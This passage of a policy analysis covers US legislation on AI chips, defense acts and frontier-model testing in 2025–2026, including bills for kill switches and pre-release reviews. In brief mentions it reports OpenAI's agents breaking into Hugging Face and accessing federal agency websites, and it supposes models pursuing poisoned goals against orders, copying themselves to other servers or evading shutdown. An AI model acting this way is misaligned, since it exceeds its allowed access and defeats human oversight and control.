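Nvidia objected that it never neglected American customers to serve others, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Eastland reports that Banks later claimed Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Those figures come from an opponent, but nobody disputes that the company lobbied hard. The White House backed Nvidia's lobbying, and the negotiators dropped the measure. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that they kept the steering committee in the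 compromise text they released on 7 December.

Banks's measure could also have held up Nvidia's sales to China by giving Americans first claim on the H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip. Huang had spent months lobbying the administration to allow those sales. It agreed in December 2025, the month in which Congress passed the defense act without the measure.

### H200 licenses and the Nvidia scandal

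The Commerce Department then approved exports of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records in November 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Tencent's 150,000 chips all ran continuously at about that speed, they could reach the evaluation bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about eight days. Real training runs are less efficient, but that many chips would still be enough to train a frontier model.

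None of the approved chips had shipped by May, however, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s to China. The administration was willing to allow 880,000 chips, but that figure does not measure how much computing power China received.

The defense bill for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, included provisions on both advanced AI and competition with China. It directed the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, whose work covers the technology's risks as well as its military uses. It also gave the Treasury Department authority to prohibit or require notification of certain American investments in Chinese technology, including AI. The Senate's version had included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other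 countries of concern, but the final bill left it out.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He admitted that smugglers had got Nvidia's chips into China but said he had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026). He also argued that no company could stop smuggling on its own. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked whether Huang had wondered who was behind Nvidia's sudden growth in Singapore. Huang said it was harder to know his customers' customers, and McCormick asked whether he was even trying.

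Republicans, who had deferred to Trump on most matters for two years, joined Democrats in attacking his ally. *Congress embraces oversight of Nvidia after years of deference to Trump* (2026) reports that the committee also voted, with no audible dissent, to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear on 17 December.

Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Banking Committee's chairman, approved three chip bills for the fiscal 2027 defense act shortly before he opened the hearing. Congressional leaders had already agreed, but the negotiators also needed Scott's approval because his committee handles export controls.

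### What the three chip bills would do

The bills address different ways China can get advanced computing power: buying chips, renting them abroad, smuggling them, or making its own.

The AI OVERWATCH Act covers both buying and renting chips. It would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban. Lawmakers circulated several drafts, so both accounts may have been correct when written. Chips lose their lead quickly, so an 18-month ban could expire just as Blackwells stopped being worth restricting.

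As Eastland describes it, the ban would leave the H200 under the present system, in which the Commerce Department decides case by case, so the 880,000 approvals could still have gone ahead. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, so on sales the bill would mostly turn his stated policy into law and make it harder for him or a successor to change.

McCormick's provision would restrict chip rentals, including the remote use of chips in Malaysia that the Commission reported. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November has a similar aim, but the department can rewrite it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

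The Chip Security Act is about smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One way to track a chip is to have a trusted server send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

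If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because congestion can also delay a message. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Because the check shows only a chip's location, it would not flag a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was renting, so the rule on remote access is needed as well as the tracking rule.

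Nvidia and others in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that rent out AI computing to use its software, which can track where processors are. That weakens the objection, though Nvidia may still prefer its own system to one the government imposes.

The MATCH Act seeks to limit China's ability to make its own chips. It would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and then the administration would have to apply American controls outside the United States. American law already claims authority over some foreign products because they contain or depend on American technology, and the Dutch and Japanese governments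 tend to resent this.

An earlier version of the bill would also have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The machines need regular maintenance, so the ban could have gradually put them out of use. The softened text would let a company service them with permission from American officials. It could be nearly as strict as the earlier version or much weaker, depending on how often officials grant permission.

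Lawmakers also circulated provisions from the BLADE Act, another chip bill, but Eastland does not list it among those that Scott approved.

### Where the 2027 act stood in early December

As of early December 2026, the negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's anonymous sources expected the text within days and said that the three bills had changed little, though negotiators can still remove a provision at the last moment.

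The defense act faced unusual difficulty in Congress this year. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a stricter voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him.

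The chip measures may make the defense act easier to pass. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three. Speaker Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have backed adding chip restrictions. A Democrat who dislikes the war could cite the chip measures as a reason to vote for the act anyway.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump will have to sign the act because he wants the defense money. Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, guessed that there was up to a 65 percent chance of at least a couple of the measures passing. Scott's approval has probably raised the odds since then. If the act fails before 3 January, the three bills will lapse with it and the new Democratic majorities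 will have to start again.

### Loss of control and model testing in the defense acts

The fiscal 2026 act does not include Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program or anything like it. The closest provision is section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models, with testing procedures and security requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped the section survive the final negotiations.

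Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to check the AI systems it uses. The team has until June 2027 to finish its framework and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues object that this could leave out the most dangerous systems. An experimental cyberattack agent with 20 users would not have to be assessed, while a popular program for drafting memos would. The number of users is a poor guide to what a system could do if it got out of control.

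The act also orders security standards for military AI, partly to protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, connects this kind of tampering to loss of control. An attacker could give a model goals that its commanders never intended, and the model might then pursue them against orders. This is a good point, but the standards would help less if a model developed such goals during ordinary training.

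The effect of these sections will depend largely on the officials who carry them out. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Kraus expects that the assessments may therefore focus less on safety than the law suggests.

Both chambers' draft defense bills for fiscal 2027 address autonomous weapons. The House draft would have the Pentagon identify which commander is responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping a system. The Senate draft has more detailed rules. The drafts also provide for reporting AI incidents within the department and for using AI agents faster and on a larger scale. A separate Senate bill, available on GovInfo, defines frontier models and reportable incidents for the Defense Department.

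Members and outside groups have asked for other additions. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a June 2026 amendment, apparently meant for the defense act, that lists risks from AI that selects targets "without meaningful human control" and from domestic surveillance. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it. In *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, asked that the Pentagon's yearly report on the Chinese military cover China's progress toward AGI and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer be required to address threats from AGI.

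Basumallik and colleagues don't mention any provision in either draft that would require companies to test commercial frontier models for loss of control before release. They describe only selected provisions, so they could have missed a minor one, but they are unlikely to have missed a mandatory program for the whole industry.

### Did the rivalry framing decide what passed?

The chip bills got much further than the evaluation bill, but other measures from the same two years suggest that invoking China doesn't fully explain when Congress acts on AI.

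| Measure | Framing | Cost to companies | Defense act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling bill | Rivalry | Very high, for universities and investors too | None | In committee |
| GAIN AI Act | Rivalry | Delayed chip sales to China | Fiscal 2026 | Removed |
| COINS Act | Rivalry | Lost investments in China | Fiscal 2026 | Law |
| DeepSeek restrictions | Rivalry | Almost none | Fiscal 2026 | Law |
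| AGI steering committee | Both | None | Fiscal 2026 | Law |
| OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH | Rivalry | Lost sales, tracking, permits | Fiscal 2027 | Cleared for the final text, per Eastland |
| Evaluation bill | Mostly shared threat | Disclosure and testing for the largest developers | None | In committee |

Framing a measure as competition with China was not enough for it to succeed. The decoupling bill was the most hostile to Chinese AI, but it attracted no cosponsors. The GAIN AI Act also failed, despite a strong argument based on rivalry with China, that American companies should get American chips before Chinese companies do.

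Both supporters and opponents of chip controls say they are trying to beat China, so that aim can't explain which side wins. At the December hearing, Huang warned that decoupling from China would immediately concede "40-50-60% of the world" to it. He argued that America wins by keeping other countries dependent on its technology. Scott argued for the opposite policy in similar terms. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), he predicted "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He was referring to which country would control it, not whether people could keep control of it.

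Cost to industry explains more of the pattern in the table. The Pentagon can stop using DeepSeek and set up a committee without hurting any American company. The decoupling bill would hurt many companies and universities, and the GAIN AI Act threatened one very powerful company. Cost also explains why the MATCH Act's sponsors dropped the ban on servicing. The act could advance despite its large cost to ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, because ASML is Dutch and has no senator representing it.

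The OVERWATCH Act would cost Nvidia less than it appears to, because the company had already told investors to expect no revenue from China and could not sell Blackwells there anyway. Nvidia would mainly lose the chance that a president might change his mind and allow those sales. The COINS Act passed even though investors had money at stake. The Treasury was already enforcing similar rules, so Congress mostly had to confirm and extend them.

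The White House's position mattered to the GAIN AI Act, but White House support was not enough to get a measure into the defense bill. In the fall of 2025, Trump asked Congress to include preemption of state AI laws in the defense act, warning that China would otherwise catch up. The proposal was under discussion for the bill, but negotiators left it out.

Inclusion in the annual defense act seems nearly necessary for these measures to become law. Every measure in the table that became law was part of it, and the two bills that stayed outside it did not advance. Inclusion in the draft is not sufficient, since the GAIN AI Act was in the draft but still did not become law. The defense act's committees routinely deal with foreign adversaries, so a bill about Chinese chips fits their work better than one about OpenAI's safety tests. Framing a bill around rivalry with China therefore probably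 does help it get into the act.

The best evidence on the scandal's influence comes from comparing Banks's efforts in 2025 and 2026. In both years he used the defense act, cited rivalry with China and faced Nvidia. In 2025 Huang had the president's full support and a good reputation in Congress. In 2026, Republicans who had usually deferred to Trump were competing to denounce Huang, and Trump told The New York Times that they should feel free to investigate Huang. Nvidia was in no position to repeat its 2025 lobbying campaign.

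The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Banks asked for something different the second time. The GAIN AI Act could have interfered with H200 sales that the administration was about to allow, while the OVERWATCH Act would ban chips that Trump already wanted to withhold. Second, the scandal coincided with other events. Democrats had won both chambers on 3 November, and the licensing records came out on 19 November. Members had been working on the three bills for months before then. The scandal probably made passage easy rather than difficult, but an OVERWATCH Act limited to Blackwells might have passed without it.

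The shared-threat side also had a major incident to cite after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in led to hearings and several new bills, but the evaluation bill was neither amended nor included in the defense act. The House passed its version of the act within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, which left little time to add the bill to that version. But timing alone does not explain the omission, because the Nvidia scandal came much later in the year and the negotiators still included the chip bills, which already had support from the leaders of both parties.

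The evaluation bill would fit in a defense act. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also authorizes the defense activities of the Energy Department, whose laboratories would run Hawley and Blumenthal's tests. Several of those tests concern sabotage and foreign weapons programs. The sponsors would need the agreement of the Senate Commerce Committee chair, much as the chip bills needed Scott's, and party leaders who wanted the bill enough to bargain for it.

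## Whether competition with China is a reason not to regulate AI

In September 2026, while Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for a vote on the evaluation bill, Republican leaders told reporters that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into regulating AI in an emergency session, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. President Trump said the United States was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins."

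Trump had already used this argument against state AI regulation. In an executive order of December 2025, he told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and he presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The country that leads in AI will be more secure than its rivals, perhaps decisively.
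2. Testing and safety duties would slow American developers enough to put that lead at risk.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Congress should therefore not impose the duties.

The conclusion follows only if the duties would prevent less harm than losing the lead would cause. Johnson and Trump played down the harm the duties would prevent. Johnson called the industry's fears for humanity overstated, and Trump called them a hoax.

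Johnson also made versions of the argument that differed greatly in strength. At a press conference on 15 September, he said that the country could not have "a moratorium on the development of AI" without losing its edge to China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, he told Fox Business that Congress did not need to "hyper-regulate this, because we'll lose the race to China", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Even a sound argument against a moratorium may be a weak argument against testing before release, because testing does not stop development.

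### What a lead is worth

Few people in Congress dispute that an American lead is useful. "Whoever wins AI wins" is a stronger claim, because it is true only if the lead lasts or the leader can quickly turn it into power over the rival. As the Commission's case for an AGI program showed, a country six months ahead keeps its advantage only if it does something decisive in that time.

A lead in AI also adds to a country's security only while the country's AI systems do what it wants. The American company OpenAI has some of the world's best models, but its agents created a security problem for the US government. The company disclosed in late September that the agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express.

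The administration has not always treated the US lead over China as decisive either. It approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If a few weeks of testing could make the United States lose the race, selling those chips could too.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of China's lag depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index and measures the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it.

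Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared American and Chinese models using votes from visitors to a website, who see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. These percentages are differences in ratings and cannot be converted into a lead in months. They are also weak evidence of how well the models do at hacking or research, because most visitors ask ordinary questions that several models answer well.

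The third estimate, four months, is the time between the releases of two particular products, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. All three estimates predate the models of late 2026. They also count from public release, and American companies sometimes hold back their best work. OpenAI canceled the release of Astra 6.1 in September because the model had failed the company's internal safety tests. The American lead may therefore be longer in the laboratories than in released products. The Commission still considered the gap in computing power significant in November 2026.

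Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lag in released models, though the true number could easily be half or twice that.

### How long each bill would delay a release

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a bill on 29 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Trump had already signed an order in June suggesting that companies share new models with the government for a 30-day review.

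The last column of the table compares each wait with a lead of seven months, or about 213 days.

| Proposal | Longest fixed wait before release | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bill | None, if the developer answers requests | 0% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | 0% |
| Trump's June order (voluntary) | 30 days | 14% |
| Warner's bill | 45 days | 21% |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | 60 days | 28% |
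| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | 90 days | 42% |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No limit | All of it, eventually |

Even these shares probably overstate the delay, because a developer can let officials test a model while its own staff are still testing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so there was time for several 45-day reviews before release. But companies now release models faster, so a review would delay a release more often.

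A review also delays each release without necessarily slowing the research behind it, because the developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one. If every American model came out 45 days late, the lead in released models would shrink from seven months to about five and a half and then stay there.

Rules that slow the research itself are more dangerous to a lead, because the loss grows every month. Suppose that American progress slows by a fraction *s* while China continues at the old American pace. A lead that starts at seven months is then, after *t* months,

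lead = 7 − *s* × *t*

If paperwork and audits slow American research by 5 percent, the lead lasts 140 months, or more than 11 years. If they slow it by 20 percent, the lead lasts just under three years. A complete halt (*s* = 1) would end it in seven months. Johnson is therefore right to worry about a long moratorium, at least if China keeps its pace, but his argument is much weaker against a 45-day test.

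If American developers slowed down, China might slow down too. If Chinese developers depend on extracting capabilities from American models, as the House committees concluded, delays in American releases would also delay them.

I have found no step in the argument where supporters put a number on the slowdown they expect.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and even if it is accurate, it measures the cost of differing state laws, not of federal tests for a handful of developers.

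John Thune of South Dakota, the leader of the Senate's Republicans, said that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without, in any way, harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race", according to Associated Press text in Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had just called for a slower pace. Companies may want rules for selfish reasons, as Hawley suspects, but they would be unlikely to ask for rules they expected to ruin them.

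### Whether China would slow down

China regulated chatbots before the United States did, although Trump claimed that China's president had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies whose services to the public can influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and their models must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions they should refuse. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

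DeepSeek built R1 while these rules were in force, so compulsory testing before release does not stop a country's developers from nearly catching up. But most of the rules protect the Communist Party from unwelcome speech and consumers from deception. A model could pass all the political tests and still copy itself to another server. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks, but it is not binding.

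The Chinese rules therefore weaken the claim that regulating AI makes a country fall behind, but they don't show that China would hold back a frontier model because it was hard to control. The talks that the United States and China agreed to in September could produce better evidence. Until they do, a cautious legislator should assume that China will keep developing frontier models. That is a strong reason to oppose a long unilateral halt, but only a weak reason to oppose a review lasting a few weeks, which would leave most of the US lead in place.

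### The Senate talks of September 2026

When a departing Anthropic researcher's warning alarmed Congress in the second week of September, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were already negotiating revisions to a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Cruz had canceled a committee vote scheduled to take place before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

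The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a power the evaluation bill does not give officials.

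Companies could challenge a block in federal court, but the senators had not settled how. The procedure could matter more to a developer than a 45-day review. If a block took effect at once, the developer would have to wait for the court to rule. If the government needed a judge's approval first, the developer might publish the model's weights before the judge ruled.

The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. That was valuable to the industry and to Cruz, who had long wanted to override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing. Stan says the main dispute is over who controls the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz said the bill was about biological and nuclear threats,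 which might leave out loss of control.

On 10 September a bipartisan AI safety bill seemed possible by the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. But by the next morning, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had reported a split over how far the bill should go. On 14 September, Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules, because "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

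Hawley and Blumenthal's letter asking for a vote became public a day later. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote in the letter, which Solender quoted. Hawley described the evaluation bill as a way to "put a little more process around" tests that the administration was already running informally. But the bill was before Cruz's committee, and Cruz was working on his own bill.

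By 29 September the talks had stopped. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He said that the earliest the committee could vote was the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress, and that this frustrated him.

The same day, Warner tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected. He spoke of the race with China, but he also made specific complaints that did not depend on it. He said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and warned against legislating hastily.

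### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the evaluation bill. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess the developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model.

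The dispute over the FRONTIER Act was mainly about how far it should limit state law. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won the House, Trahan began to rewrite the bill, and on 19 November she released an outline with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, section 9(b) would prevent a state from newly requiring a report within three days. A federal floor would allow the three-day rule and preempt only weaker rules, such as a 30-day deadline.

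Trahan's version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him. A federal floor would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain from the bill, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones.

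Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would allow federal shutdown orders and require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a milder version in which companies would control the switch. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, he planned to seek unanimous consent for it on 16 September because he considered a broader AI bill "impossible" before the midterms and unlikely after them.

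A kill switch is a useful test of the race argument. It delays no release, and a developer that never has an emergency would hardly notice it. Trump had earlier said that he favored the idea, according to the Hindustan Times. If fear of losing to China were the main obstacle to safety law, Lieu and Moran's bill should have advanced well ahead of the others, but House leaders adjourned without acting on it. (The shutdown orders themselves could still worry someone concerned about the race, since an official might use them too readily.)

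### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and with them control of the legislative calendar. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The poll question combined AI and data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices rather than rogue AI agents.

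Trump remains president, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House if every member voted, and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. The last-minute concessions needed to pass a safety bill will therefore probably go to Republicans or the White House, and preemption is the obvious one to offer.

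The new majority is itself divided. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their authority. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader and passed over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Proposals also range from Trahan's audits to Ro Khanna's planned bill, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until guardrails are in place.

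### What blocked the bills

Disagreement over terms stopped the Senate draft. Cruz gave this as the reason, and the senators reportedly disagreed about how strong the rules should be, who would control the tests and what would happen to state laws. This explanation is less certain because much of the reporting relies on anonymous aides and lobbyists, and the senators published no text. Preemption of state laws was clearly part of the dispute, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether Klobuchar would have accepted it in exchange for stronger tests.

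Lack of time only partly explains why that disagreement ended in failure. The House had one week in session after the warnings of mid-September, and John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution that could reach a vote in time. But in June, when there was still time, many Democrats already preferred to wait until after the election, hoping to have more say over the legislation. Asked about passing something that year, Cantwell answered, "It's June." Leaders also found time in the lame-duck session for the chip bills, which had broader support.

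White House opposition was probably the biggest obstacle to a law, because even a finished Senate bill would have needed Trump's signature. It also affected the House, where Johnson largely deferred to Trump. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and a leader of the House's AI caucus, thought several bills had enough support to pass and called their failure "very much a leadership issue."

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Neither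 a federal recess nor a dispute with Democrats could explain its failure. One case cannot prove that the letter stopped the bill, but it fits the pattern in Washington.

The argument about competition with China did less to block AI regulation than politicians' speeches suggest. Thune and Cruz both spoke of a race, but both spent weeks negotiating a power to block American models. Some Republicans also used the argument to defend a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but other Republicans disliked the moratorium, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The argument seems to serve mainly as a public reason for leaders who already oppose regulation. It may have had more influence on Trump, since his advisers Jensen Huang and David Sacks had urged him to let AI develop freely to outpace China.

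Trump did leave open the possibility of regulation. The commitment that he and the executives signed at the White House on 29 September says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This suggests he does not believe that any legal duty would make the United States lose the race with China.

### Rivalry as a reason for safety rules

Hostility to China can also win votes for AI safety laws. Moran, who wanted both to win the race and to require a kill switch, became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026. Its members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Marsha Blackburn asked for checks on Chinese models before she cosponsored the evaluation bill. Hawley, who wrote the decoupling bill, argued in The Washington Post on 29 September for mandatory testing of models before deployment, citing national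 security, according to Roll Call.

It makes sense to link competition with China to loss of control. People who fear that China will steal American models have a reason to require developers to secure the weights, and those who fear Chinese cyberattacks have a reason to find out whether an American model can carry them out if stolen. Testing for these dangers requires the same access and many of the same experts as testing for loss of control.

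These examples show that legislators can hold both concerns, but not that one led to the other. Moran might have supported a kill switch even if China had no AI industry. Rules won in this way may also cover too little. Romney and Reed's bill, for example, left out loss of control.

### Public opinion and the missing experiment

Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development in return for safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition with China, surveyed about 3,100 adults in the spring of 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This result counts against the idea that politicians who cite the race with China are following their voters. But the question described slower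 development only in the abstract, and some people might answer differently if told that China would take the lead.

A survey experiment could measure that difference. The pollster would describe the same testing bill to three randomly assigned groups of 1,500 people. One group would read only the description, another would also read Johnson's warning about China, and the third would read the warning and a reply that testing would help keep American models out of Chinese hands. With support near 50 percent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.6 percentage points between two groups. If the warning lowered support by 15 points and the reply restored it, supporters of testing would know which argument to make. If neither moved opinion by more than a point or two, the argument about racing China would matter mostly among politicians.

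### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The dispute over delay is the easiest to settle, because companies already give government experts early access to some models. The Commerce Department could publish how many days each review took and whether the company was waiting for the result or still preparing the release. If reviews typically added two or three days, competition with China would be a much weaker argument against testing. The argument would deserve a serious answer if reviews added four months, the shortest gap Epoch recorded between American and Chinese models.

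The lag between American and Chinese models needs better measurement. Testers should give both countries' models the same unpublished tasks, so that no developer can train on them, and repeat the comparison every few months. If a testing law took effect, they could see whether the lag shrank faster than before. They would also need to check whether Chinese models improved more slowly when American releases came later, as the House committees' findings imply.

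Evidence about China's intentions is harder to get. A Chinese decision to delay a leading model because of a control problem would be much stronger evidence that China takes loss of control seriously than a framework document, especially if it could be confirmed through inspections or the new incident channel. If a Chinese developer released a model after its own tests had shown the model evading shutdown, that would be evidence to the contrary.

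A recorded vote in Congress would help more than further interviews. Members could start with the AI Kill Switch Act because it requires no waiting period before release, and a representative who voted against it would have to explain how requiring an off switch helps China even when the switch is not used.
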